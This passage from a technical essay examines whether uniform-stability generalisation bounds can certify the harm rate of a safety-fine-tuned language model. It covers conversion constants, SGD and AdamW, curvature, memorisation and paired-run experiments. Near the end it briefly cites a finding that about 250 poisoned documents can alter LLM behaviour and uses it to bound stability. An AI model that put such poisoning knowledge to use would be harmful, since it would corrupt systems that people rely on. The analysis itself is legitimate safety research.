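McDiarmid's inequality also needs the prompts to be independent draws from P. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 200 requests, each worded in fifty ways. Then only the 200 groups of wordings are independent, and swapping one group replaces fifty examples. With ε_stab = 0.0001, c becomes 100 × 0.0001 + 1/200 = 0.015, and the bound rises from 0.037 to about 0.27. No version of the argument covers prompts from outside P, however small δ is.

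### Better rates

If ε_stab shrinks like 1/√n, which is the best trade-off between fitting the data and staying stable in many convex problems, the 2002 bound does not shrink at all. At δ = 0.05 it stays above 2.4 for every n. Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 paper removed this obstacle with the bound

gap ≤ 8 × √((2ε_stab + 1/n) × ln(8/δ)).

The proof uses many hypothetical, independent repetitions of the training run and a rule that selects one with nearly the largest gap. The rule adds randomness to its choice, using a technique from privacy research, so that no single example has much influence on which run it selects. This makes the selection stable too, so even the selected run's gap is small on average.

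In 2019 they improved the dependence on ε_stab again:

gap ≤ C × [ε_stab × log n × log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n)],

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, which appeared at a conference in 2020, replaced log(n/δ) with log(1/δ) and gave a much shorter proof.

That proof writes the gap as an average of n terms, one for each training prompt. Term i compares the population risk with the loss on prompt i, for a model trained with prompt i replaced by a fresh one. This replacement changes the gap by at most 2ε_stab. It also makes each term average to zero over prompt i when the other prompts stay fixed, so the terms are only weakly correlated. The 2002 argument doesn't use this weak correlation, and would give the same result if all the terms rose and fell together.

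To exploit the weak correlation, the proof divides the prompts into two halves, each half into two quarters, and so on down to single prompts. It then works back up, averaging out each term's dependence on more and more of the other prompts:

1. At a level where blocks contain m prompts, the proof averages each term over the m prompts in the neighbouring block. By McDiarmid's inequality, this typically changes the term by about √m × 2ε_stab.
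2. With everything outside a block held fixed, the m changes inside it are independent and average to zero. Their sum is therefore about √m times a single change, or m × 2ε_stab.
3. There are n/m blocks, so the changes at one level add up to at most about n × 2ε_stab, whatever m is.
4. There are about log₂ n levels, which is where the factor log n comes from.

Averaging out everything else leaves term i dependent only on prompt i. The n remaining terms are independent, and their sum is of order √n. Dividing the total by n gives a stability part of order ε_stab × log n and a sampling part of order 1/√n.

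### The same bounds in numbers

Bousquet and colleagues state their final bound only up to a constant, but their intermediate results have explicit ones. Write p = ln(e/δ), which is 4.0 for δ = 0.05. Combining their Theorem 4 with Lemmas 1 and 7 gives

gap ≤ 2ε_stab + e × [24√2 × p × ε_stab × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 4√(p/n)],

where ⌈log₂ n⌉ is log₂ n rounded up, or 14. With ε_stab = 0.0001, the first term in the bracket is 33.9 × 4.0 × 0.0001 × 14 = 0.19 and the second is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. The bound is 2.718 × 0.27 = 0.73, twenty times the swap version of the older bound. Some of this is slack in the proof, which rounds generously. Redoing the calculation for exactly 10,000 prompts and choosing the best p brings it down to about 0.50.

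The 2019 proof also ends with explicit constants:

gap ≤ 32ε_stab × ln(5n³/δ) × log₂ n + (2/√n) × √ln(4/δ).

For ε_stab = 0.0001, this is 0.0032 × 32.2 × 13.3 + 0.02 × 2.09 = 1.41, which is vacuous.

A much simpler conversion does better than all of these at ε_stab = 0.01. In their 2018 paper, Feldman and Vondrák also proved that the average of the squared gap is at most 16ε_stab² + 2/n. A square can't be negative, so Markov's inequality now applies (in this form it is called Chebyshev's inequality), and with probability at least 1 − δ

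gap ≤ √((16ε_stab² + 2/n)/δ).

With ε_stab = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is √(0.0018/0.05) = 0.19. The table compares the conversions for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Conversion | Growth of the stability part | Gap if ε_stab = 0.0001 | Gap if ε_stab = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 (swap version) | ε_stab × √n | 0.037 | 2.5 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √ε_stab | 0.31 | 2.6 |
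| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018, squared gap | ε_stab | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε_stab × (log n)² | 1.4 | 137 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | ε_stab × log n | 0.73 | 52 |

The squared-gap bound makes one of the earlier results non-vacuous. For the non-convex example, with ε_stab = 0.015, it gives 0.28, so a training harm rate of 1% leads to a certified rate of 29%. This is weak but still below the 40% before training. The guarantee covers the average over seeds and depends on the illustrative values L = 1 and β = 10. For the convex example, with ε_stab = 0.06, the bound is 1.08, which is still vacuous.

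The squared-gap bound grows quickly as δ shrinks, because it depends on 1/√δ rather than on a logarithm. Dividing δ = 0.05 among twenty training runs leaves 0.0025 for each, which raises the bound from 0.19 to 0.85. At δ = 0.001 the bound is 1.3. With ε_stab = 0.0001 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it is 14, compared with 0.08 for the 2002 bound.

A bound with a better rate in n can therefore be looser for any dataset a developer is likely to have. With ε_stab = 1/√n, the case that motivated the newer work, and δ still 0.05, the squared-gap bound falls below 1 at 360 prompts and the other 2018 bound at about 420,000. The bound of Bousquet and colleagues, with the constants above, falls below 1 only at about 100 million prompts, and becomes smaller than the second 2018 bound only at around 80 billion. A certifier should fix δ and the list of bounds beforehand, then compute every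 valid bound whose constants are known and use the smallest.

### The limits of any conversion

Part of the gap comes from the random draw of prompts rather than from stability. Suppose the developer fixed the model before drawing any prompts, so that ε_stab = 0. Its harm rate on 10,000 prompts would still differ from its harm rate on P, as it would in a test on held-out prompts. The 2002 formula gives 0.012 for this case.

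Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that no conversion based on uniform stability alone can avoid either part. For losses between 0 and 1, they construct an algorithm and a distribution for which, with probability at least 3/64,

gap ≥ ε_stab/4 + 1/(32√n).

The construction has so many possible examples that a training set is unlikely to contain two closely related ones. The algorithm shifts its predictions slightly towards the examples it has seen, which lowers the training risk but leaves the population risk unchanged, and this gap produces the first term. The second term arises because half of the possible examples have twice the loss of the others, and a training set will sometimes draw more than half of its examples from the low-loss group by chance.

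This lower bound matches the upper bound of Bousquet and colleagues up to logarithmic factors, but with ε_stab = 0.01 and n = 10,000 the lower bound is 0.0028, while the smallest upper bound in the table is 0.19. The lower bound also does not strictly rule out a smaller B at δ = 0.05, because a certificate with that δ may fail 5% of the time and 3/64 is only about 4.7%.

According to *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026), Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy improved the rate to order 1/n in 2021 by adding an assumption that ties the variance of the loss to its average. But their result bounds how much worse the trained model is than the best available one, which is not the quantity a certificate needs.

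Two papers from 2026, *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* and *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed the remaining factor of log n. The second also proved that the result is the best possible in the worst case. For deterministic algorithms with losses between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap, measured by its p-th moment, is of order

ε_stab × p + √(p/n),

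capped at 1. This settles the rate. For a certificate at δ = 0.05, p is about 4, and with ε_stab = 0.01 and n = 10,000 the expression equals 0.06. If the constant in front of it were 1, the developer would have a useful certificate, and if it were 17 the bound would be vacuous. A bound stated "up to constants" is compatible with both, so it certifies nothing until someone works the constant out. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (2026) does include a supplement with every constant calculation, and a developer would need to carry those constants through to a value of B before using the result.

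## Putting a language model's fine-tuning run into the formula

The worked examples so far have used L = 1 and β = 10, convenient values that did not come from a language model. A developer who wants a real certificate has to check that the theorem covers the fine-tuning run, and then replace both values.

### A documented recipe

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models with about a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, a public set of conversations meant to teach a model to be helpful and harmless. This is general assistant training rather than dedicated safety training, but the mechanics are the same. The step size rose during a warm-up and then stayed constant. They trained each model with a range of step sizes until it overfitted.

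The non-convex theorem requires step sizes that never increase and never exceed c/t at step t. The warm-up breaks the first condition. A constant step size α meets the second only if c is at least αT, which is 30 for α = 0.001 and the 30,000 steps of the running example. Putting c = 30 and β = 10 into the theorem gives a bound of about 2.9. Shrinking the step size gradually would not help much. Rofin and colleagues cite evidence that a constant step size performs about as well as the usual cosine schedule. The cosine schedule also keeps step sizes far above c/t for most of the run.

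The theorem also assumes that T is fixed in advance. If a developer stops training when the loss on held-out prompts begins to rise, T depends on the data, and swapping one training prompt could change it. The developer can easily avoid this by choosing T beforehand.

### Constant steps

With a constant step α, the recursion for the distance between the two runs becomes

E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ (1 + αβ) × E[δ_t] + 2αL/n.

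Each addition then grows over all the remaining steps. Summing the geometric series gives

E[δ_T] ≤ (2L/(βn)) × ((1 + αβ)^T − 1),

and multiplying by L turns this into a bound on ε_stab. It also covers a warm-up, as long as no step is larger than α.

With L = 1, β = 10, α = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the fraction in front is 0.00002 and the growth factor is 1.01. The bound passes 1 after about 1,090 steps, when SGD has processed roughly a ninth of the prompts. Collecting more data hardly delays this, because n appears only in the fraction. With a million prompts, the bound would pass 1 after about 1,550 steps.

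| Step size α | β | Growth factor per step | Steps until the bound passes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 10 | 1.0003 | about 36,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1.01 | about 1,090 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.1 | 138 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 3 | 15 |

Only the first row still gives a useful bound after three passes, at 0.16 after 30,000 steps. But with L = 1, steps that small can move the parameters by at most 0.9 over the whole run. Whether that is far enough to teach a model to refuse is an empirical question. Rofin and colleagues found that runs with smaller steps could reach the same training loss as runs with larger ones while changing the model's internal representations less. However, runs with smaller steps usually need more of them, and the bound's growth depends on the product αT.

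The burn-in argument helps a little. For a single pass of 10,000 steps at α = 0.001, the best burn-in is about 9,375 steps. SGD has a 94% chance of using the changed prompt in that time, and the proof assumes the worst case if it does. The remaining 625 steps add 0.01, which brings the bound to about 0.95. If SGD picks prompts at random with repeats allowed, the exact chance of having used the changed prompt is lower, and the bound improves to about 0.62. Both bounds are above the model's 40% harm rate before training.

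Training in batches of 50 prompts reduces three passes to 600 steps. The changed prompt is fifty times as likely to take part in a step but supplies only a fiftieth of the gradient, so it still adds 2αL/n per step on average. At α = 0.001 the bound after 600 steps is only 0.008, but the parameters can also move only a fiftieth as far as with single-prompt steps. If the developer makes the steps fifty times larger to compensate, the bound passes 1 after 27 steps.

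One fact works in the developer's favour. Both imaginary runs start from the same pretrained model, so T counts only the fine-tuning steps. The trillions of words that went into pretraining add nothing to the bound, provided that the safety prompts were not among them. (If they were, swapping a prompt would change the starting point as well.)

### Does a bigger model have bigger constants?

The SGD formulas do not contain the number of parameters, so a larger model can have a worse bound only if its L or β is larger.

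β is a demanding quantity. At any point in parameter space, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. β has to be at least as large as every eigenvalue, ignoring signs, for every prompt and at every point that training might reach. A deep network has no such finite limit over the whole space, because the gradient for one layer contains the weights of the other layers and grows with them. The developer would have to keep the parameters within some distance of the pretrained model, for example by projecting them back after each step, and then bound the curvature in that region.

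*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) measures curvature in large models. The largest, OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, had "extremely large negative eigenvalues" on a sample of Wikipedia text. The paper also compares two Pythia models trained on the same data. Changing the measurement settings affected the curvature estimates less for the model with 1.4 billion parameters than for the one with 160 million. This is encouraging for measuring curvature in large models, but it doesn't show that curvature itself rises or falls with size.

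Estimates that ignore the interactions between layers are too inaccurate to use, although measuring each layer separately would take much less compute. When Granziol and Juarev tried this in the same paper, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write code, the error averaged about 1.2 times the quantity they wanted to estimate.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use a method that needs less computation. They find the smallest step, η_c, in the direction of the next update that would increase the loss, and report 2/η_c as the curvature. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In OLMo-2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the measure fell early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the shorter training stage that followed.

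This means that the fixed starting point for fine-tuning is sharply curved. Rofin and colleagues trace the effect to the shrinking of the step size towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle into sharper regions. Curvature can therefore depend as much on the number and size of the steps a model has already taken as on its number of parameters.

None of these measurements can serve as β in a certificate, because they give only lower bounds on β and the theorem requires an upper bound. Kalra and colleagues show that, when the loss is close to quadratic, their measure is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how far the gradient points in each direction, so it never exceeds the largest eigenvalue. Every measurement also comes only from points that training visited.

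Gradient norms have the same problem. Training logs usually record the norm of a batch's average gradient, but the gradients for individual prompts can be much larger and partly cancel when averaged.

### Training at the edge of stability

On a valley-shaped loss, gradient descent overshoots and diverges if the curvature is above 2/α. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that in neural networks trained by gradient descent on their full dataset, the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/α and then hover there, while the loss keeps falling over longer stretches, though unevenly. They named this the edge of stability.

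Language models often behave the same way. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each one, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation, corrected for negative curvature, and simulated training on it at several step sizes. At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed bounded at the step size used in pretraining but diverged at a slightly larger one.

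This affects whether β grows with model size. At the edge of stability, the largest curvature is about 2/α, where α is the step size the developer chose, so αβ is at least about 2 regardless of model size. If the developer halves the step size, the curvature may double. With the optimisers used for language models, the relevant curvature is that of a rescaled loss, and the threshold is not exactly 2/α.

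When αβ = 2, the growth factor in the stability bound is 3 per step. The last row of the table shows this case for α = 0.001, and the bound there is vacuous after 15 steps.

The factor of 3 is too pessimistic. In the sharpest direction at the edge, the factor |1 − αk| from the one-parameter example is |1 − 2| = 1, so two nearby runs each jump across the valley but stay the same distance apart. The theorem's factor of 3 comes from treating this curvature as if it were negative.

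Cai and colleagues found some directions with negative curvature throughout pretraining, but after the warm-up, the strongest negative curvature was less than a tenth of the strongest positive curvature. That would limit the growth factor to 1.2, and the bound would pass 1 after 76 steps instead of 15. The bound still grows with smaller steps, but more slowly.

Even 1.2 may be too low for a proof, because it describes the average loss over all the data. Cai and colleagues point out that the most negative curvature is, on average, lower on a small batch than on the full data, and that the difference can be substantial. Training on one prompt at a time uses the smallest possible batch.

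In real training, the growth does not go on forever. Cai and colleagues compared real training with the uncorrected quadratic approximation, and the approximation diverged while the real loss remained stable. But a stable loss doesn't imply that two runs stay close together, since they could reach equally low losses with different parameters. Measuring how far apart they end up requires an experiment with both runs.

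Fine-tuning may not reach the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues found that the effect disappears when either the step size or the batch size is small enough, and fine-tuning steps tend to be small. That would lower αβ, but the loss would still be non-convex, so the growth factor would still be above 1.

### Adam brings the parameter count back

Developers rarely fine-tune language models with plain SGD. They usually use AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. At each step, AdamW divides the first average by the square root of the second and moves the parameter by α times the result. It also shrinks the parameter slightly, which is called weight decay. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how quickly the averages discount older gradients and are unrelated to the smoothness constant β.

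The division cancels out the size of the gradient, so each parameter moves by roughly α however steep the loss is. *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) proves a limit on how far each parameter can move in one step of Adam, which is AdamW without the weight decay. For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the values in Cai and colleagues' runs, the limit is about 1.17α. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) proves a similar limit, which gives 1.41α for the same settings.

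This applies to each parameter separately, so it can't simply replace L. The stability proof uses the length of the whole update, which can be √d times as large for a model with d parameters. Kalra and colleagues found that 0.00003 was a good step size for teaching OLMo-2 7B mathematics while preserving its general abilities. With that step size, one Adam step could move the parameters of a billion-parameter model by as much as 1.1, compared with 0.00003 for an SGD step with L = 1.

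If the changed prompt pushed the two runs in opposite directions by the full amount, it would add 2.2 to the distance each time it came up. With 10,000 prompts and L = 1, the bound would pass 1 after about 4,500 steps, even if the distance never grew between those occurrences. Real updates are unlikely to come close to this worst case, but a proof has to cover it, so the bound again depends on the size of the model.

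Nguyen, Reddi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Algorithmic Stability and Generalization of Adaptive Optimization Methods*, derived stability bounds for Adam by tracking two distances at once: the one between the parameters and the one between the averages of squared gradients. Their analysis sets β₁ to zero, which leaves out the averaging of gradients. With a fixed β₂, the bound contains the factor

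exp((1 − β₂) × D × T),

where D depends on L and β and is never below 1.5. For β₂ = 0.999 and T = 30,000, this is at least e⁴⁵, even with steps of c/t. The exponential disappears if β₂ approaches 1 at the right rate during training, which turns Adam into an older method called Adagrad.

Nguyen and colleagues also show that the bound for AdamW can be independent of T if the weight decay is strong enough to outweigh the curvature. Hardt and colleagues have a simpler version of this result for SGD, in which weight decay of strength μ replaces β by β − μ in the growth factor. With β = 10, stopping the growth takes μ = 10, whereas Cai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 in their runs. At α = 0.001, a decay of 10 would shrink every parameter by 1% per step and halve it in 69 steps, apart from whatever the gradient updates restored. This would wreck the pretrained model.

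Putting the averaging of gradients back in matters because averaging is a form of momentum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) recounts an earlier proof that Nesterov momentum, one kind, can make ε_stab grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the loss is convex. A developer can avoid all these difficulties by fine-tuning with plain SGD, at the risk of slower or worse training.

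### Clipping the gradient, and the other L

Many developers clip gradients, scaling any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold, often 1, down to that threshold. Hardt and colleagues remark that this directly bounds L. But L enters the proof in two places, and clipping bounds it only in the first, where it limits how far a step on the changed prompt can move the parameters. Clipping has no effect on the second, which is how fast the harm rate changes as the parameters move.

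Clipping leaves the growth factor 1 + αβ intact, because replacing each gradient with the nearest vector of permitted length never increases the difference between two gradients. The convex theorem may no longer apply, because a clipped gradient need not be the gradient of any convex loss. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that there are now stability bounds for clipped SGD on smooth convex losses, but that the non-convex case remains largely unexplored when gradients are occasionally enormous.

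The second L belongs to the harm rate, and the developer can work it out from the model's word probabilities. Suppose that responses have at most m tokens (words or word fragments), and that the gradient of the log-probability of any single token has norm at most G. For a prompt with harm probability f, the gradient of f is the average over responses y of

(h(y) − f) × (gradient of the log-probability of y),

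where h(y) is again the judge's verdict. The log-probability of y is a sum over its tokens. Given the tokens before it, each token's gradient averages to zero, so the contributions add up like the steps of a random walk, in proportion to √m. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

gradient norm of f ≤ √(f(1 − f)) × G√m ≤ ½ × G√m.

For m = 300 and G = 1, this factor is 8.7. In the constant-step example, with clipping at 1, the bound would pass 1 after about 870 steps instead of 1,090. The mismatch between the training loss and the certified loss is one of the easier ones to repair, because a factor of nine makes little difference compared with the bound's exponential growth.

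### Adapters and reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adapters. They freeze each large weight matrix and train a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Having fewer trainable parameters does not by itself change the bound under SGD, but it does under Adam. With ten million trainable parameters instead of a billion, Adam's largest possible step is ten times shorter at the same α.

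However, multiplying the two thin matrices can make a convex loss non-convex. For example, the loss ½(ab − 1)², where a and b stand in for the matrices, is convex in the product ab. As a function of a and b separately, it has curvatures of +1 and −1 at a = b = 0, so two runs can drift apart there. The gradient with respect to a has b as a factor, so L and β are finite only if the developer limits the size of the adapter's weights.

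Reinforcement learning departs further from the theorem's assumptions than supervised fine-tuning does. In supervised fine-tuning, two models with nearly identical parameters receive nearly the same update from the same prompt, because the target refusal is the same. In reinforcement learning, each model is trained on a response it generated, so a tiny difference in parameters can change one word and lead to an entirely different response and update.

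On average over the random choices, this is repairable. The proof may pair the two runs' random choices so that they write the same response as often as possible. Since the bound on the harm rate's gradient holds for any set of responses that a judge might label harmful, the chance that the two responses differ is at most ½ × G√m times the distance between the runs. When they do differ, updates clipped at norm C add at most 2αC to that distance. The growth factor becomes

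1 + α(β + CG√m).

With m = 300 and C = G = 1, the effective smoothness constant rises from 10 to about 27, and the bound exceeds 1 after about 360 steps. The repair cannot give a guarantee for one fixed seed, because the choice of a word then changes abruptly at a threshold, and no finite growth factor bounds that change.

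## Checking by experiment whether training is stable

The formulas so far give upper limits on ε_stab, and the true value could be far lower. Experiments can show that ε_stab is too large to be useful, but not that it is small. A developer can fine-tune on the original 10,000 prompts and again with one prompt swapped, then compare how often the two models respond harmfully to some prompt. Averaged over enough seeds, the difference is a lower limit on ε_stab, because ε_stab is the largest such difference over all training sets and all prompts. A certificate needs an upper limit, and however many swaps the developer tries, an untried one could have a larger effect.

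### Memorised examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how strongly an algorithm memorises training example i:

mem(i) = P(correct on example i after training on S) − P(correct on example i after training on S without it).

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. In safety training, "correct" would mean a harmless response, so mem(i) would be how much the probability of a harmful response to prompt i rises when the developer leaves that prompt out of training.

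Suppose leaving one prompt out of training raises the probability of a harmful response to it from 0.1 to 0.6. ε_stab is defined by swaps rather than removals, but replacing this prompt with an unrelated one that has little effect on it would also change the loss by about 0.5. This one example makes ε_stab about 0.5 or higher, even if the other 9,999 have no measurable influence. With a training harm rate of 1%, the certified average harm rate would then be at least about 51%, worse than the 40% before training.

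Feldman argues that accurate models often have to memorise. The argument applies to long-tailed data, in which many rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the total. A sample of n examples will contain many kinds exactly once. Some of these kinds have a frequency of about 1/n, so fitting that example helps with new examples of the same kind. Others are so rare that they will almost never come up again. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two, so an algorithm that fits the useful examples must fit the useless ones too.

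In Feldman's illustration, 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the sample. An algorithm that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. Memorising such examples can therefore lower the population risk while raising ε_stab, which worsens the stability bound.

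The argument depends on labels being hard to predict from the rest of the data, so it is weaker for safety training. In the running example every target is a refusal, and a model that has learned to refuse 9,999 harmful requests will probably refuse the last one without having been trained on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites later support for Feldman's account in image and language tasks, but calls it unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to typical data sets.

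Uniform stability also covers training sets that P would almost never produce, such as one made up of 9,999 rewordings of a single English request and one request in Zulu. If the model refuses requests in Zulu only when the Zulu example is in the training set, ε_stab is large.

### Measurements of memorisation

Measuring mem(i) directly requires retraining many times without example i, to average out the effect of the random seed, and repeating this for every other example. For 50,000 examples this would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used a method that needs far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 image classifiers per data set, each on a random 70% of the examples, so each example was missing from the training data of about 30% of the classifiers. They then compared accuracy on each example between classifiers trained with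 it and those trained without it.

All the subsets have the same size, so this comparison amounts to swapping the example for another chosen at random. Each estimate averages over these swaps, and an average can't exceed the maximum. Apart from sampling error, each estimate is therefore a lower bound on ε_stab for training sets of that size.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation estimate of 0.3 or more, and some were close to 1. So for a loss that counts wrong answers, ε_stab for that training procedure is close to its maximum. Memorisation also helped test accuracy. Removing the 32% most memorised examples lowered it by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

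Some training examples also affected images that the classifier had not trained on. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 0.15. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those depended this strongly on just one training image. When the effect was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

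Retraining only part of a network can hide how much it depends on individual examples. To save time, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on the random subsets. Only 38 examples had memorisation estimates above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already learned from every example, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer made little difference. A developer who measures the stability of safety training must therefore repeat every step that used the safety prompts.

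Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They trained 400 models on each of three collections of text (news articles, web pages and Wikipedia). Each model had about 112 million parameters and was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents. They measured how often the model's most probable next token was correct. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates their definition of counterfactual memorization with a general measure of accuracy.

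Among the news articles listed, the most memorised one, written entirely in capital letters, scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. Reports of particular events tended to have intermediate to high scores, while formulaic stock-market notices with many near-copies scored about 0.04. For 85% of the news articles, the score never rose above 0.2 during training.

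Influence on other texts was usually close to zero, but it reached 0.38 for a validation article that differed from a training article only in its web address. Between two articles about the same ice hockey game, with slightly different wording, it was 0.07. This suggests that a training prompt mostly affects near-copies of itself. But the researchers suspect that models with a deeper understanding of language would also show strong influence between texts that share meaning but not wording, which would matter for rephrased harmful requests.

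These models differ from a safety-tuned one. They are tiny by current standards, and they were trained from random parameters for 60 passes over their data, whereas the running example uses three. Memorisation grew steadily with the number of passes. Next-token accuracy is also a different loss from the harm rate.

A developer could apply the same method to safety training by fine-tuning 400 copies of the pretrained model, each on a random half of the 10,000 prompts. About 200 copies would have trained on any given prompt and about 200 would not, and the difference between the two groups would be that prompt's memorisation score. The sampling error in each score would have a standard deviation of at most 0.05, but the largest of 10,000 such errors could be about 0.19. A score of 0.2 for the most memorised prompt might therefore be noise, but a score of 0.5 would show that ε_stab is too large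 for a useful certificate.

### Swapping several examples

Even if no single example has a measurable effect, a small group of them might, and this also puts a lower limit on ε_stab. Suppose that replacing k training examples changes the expected loss on some prompt by D. The developer can make the same change one example at a time, through a chain of training sets S₀, S₁, …, S_k in which each set differs from the next in one position. The total change is the sum of the changes at each link:

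D = [loss after S₀ − loss after S₁] + … + [loss after S_{k−1} − loss after S_k].

By definition, no link can contribute more than ε_stab. So D ≤ k × ε_stab, and therefore

ε_stab ≥ D/k.

If 20 training examples can change the harm probability on one prompt from 0 to 1, ε_stab is at least 1/20, or 0.05. This lower bound does not depend on the number of training prompts, n.

The best conversions work well when ε_stab is about 1/n, and the argument also shows how strict that condition is. If ε_stab = 1/n, then for any prompt, changing the model from never responding harmfully to always doing so requires replacing all n examples.

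Large models don't seem to be this stable in pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to alter the behaviour of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean data.

If 250 examples could change the harm probability on some prompt from 0 to 1 in safety training too, ε_stab would be at least 0.004 for every n. With ε_stab at 0.004, 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the squared-gap conversion gives a bound of about 0.10, which could still be useful, but more data would never bring it below 0.07. The bound from Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 conversion would rise with more data, from about 1.0 at 10,000 prompts to 9.8 at a million.

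This calculation requires the definition of ε_stab to cover the corrupted examples. A developer who checks every example could exclude them by restricting the definition to harmful prompts paired with genuine refusals. The theorem would still hold, provided that P produces only such pairs. The true ε_stab could then be lower, but the formulas for SGD would give a smaller bound only if the restriction also lowered L or β.

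### Paired training runs

The proofs for SGD compare two hypothetical training runs that differ in one training example. *On the Algorithmic Stability of SGD in Deep Learning*, a 2020 preprint, reports an experiment with real pairs of such runs on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Both runs in a pair used the same seed and order of examples, and the experimenters turned off every source of randomness in the hardware. They trained 40 pairs at each of eight training-set sizes from 15,000 to 50,000. After 100,000 steps, they recorded the distance between the two sets of parameters and the largest difference in loss on any of 10,000 test images.

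They first tried the method on logistic regression, a simple model with a convex loss. The largest difference in loss, the distance between the parameters, and the generalisation gap all shrank slightly faster than 1/n, much as the theory predicts. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to 1/n falls by 70% as n grows from 15,000 to 50,000. For the neural networks, their fitted curves imply the following changes over that range.

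| Data and optimiser | Fall in the largest loss difference | Fall in the generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), plain SGD | 10% | 19% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), plain SGD | none | 44% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), SGD with momentum | 19% | 34% |

In all three cases the gap shrank faster than the measured instability, so uniform stability did not explain how well these networks generalised. The experiment used cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, so one confidently wrong answer can make the largest difference very large. The harm rate can't exceed 1 and might be less prone to this problem. The networks also made between 64 and about 850 passes over their data, which gave the changed example far more opportunities to affect training than three passes would.

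The distance between the parameters did not shrink with n at a useful rate either, and over some ranges it grew. This is a problem for the proofs, which bound the difference in loss by bounding that distance. But two networks with very different parameters can still behave similarly. For the house-number networks, the experimenters tested models along the straight line between the two sets of parameters and found no loss of accuracy. For the photograph networks trained with momentum, accuracy fell sharply along that line.

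In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of divergence by changing the parameters instead of the data. They copied a network partway through training, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Some alterations imitated one extra training step, which is close to what happens when SGD first uses a swapped example. They then measured the barrier between the finished networks, which is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between them.

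In a ResNet-20 with random starting parameters, changing a single parameter at the start produced a barrier. The same changes had much less effect after just 0.5% of training. Neither the barrier nor the distance between the parameters grew exponentially over time, whereas the constant-step formula assumes growth by a factor of 1 + αβ at every step. That assumption makes the formula vacuous after about a thousand steps. These measurements support the suspicion that the formula is too pessimistic, but they do not supply a smaller growth factor that a proof could use.

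Fine-tuning begins from a pretrained model, and Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. But longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. When they fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, the version pretrained longest had the largest barriers on two of the tasks. They speculate that BERT had fitted its pretraining data too closely. OLMo, a more modern model, could also become less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

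In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between two runs' parameters had little or no relation to the barrier between them. A proof based only on this distance may therefore use the wrong quantity for language models, as the preprint had already suggested for image classifiers.

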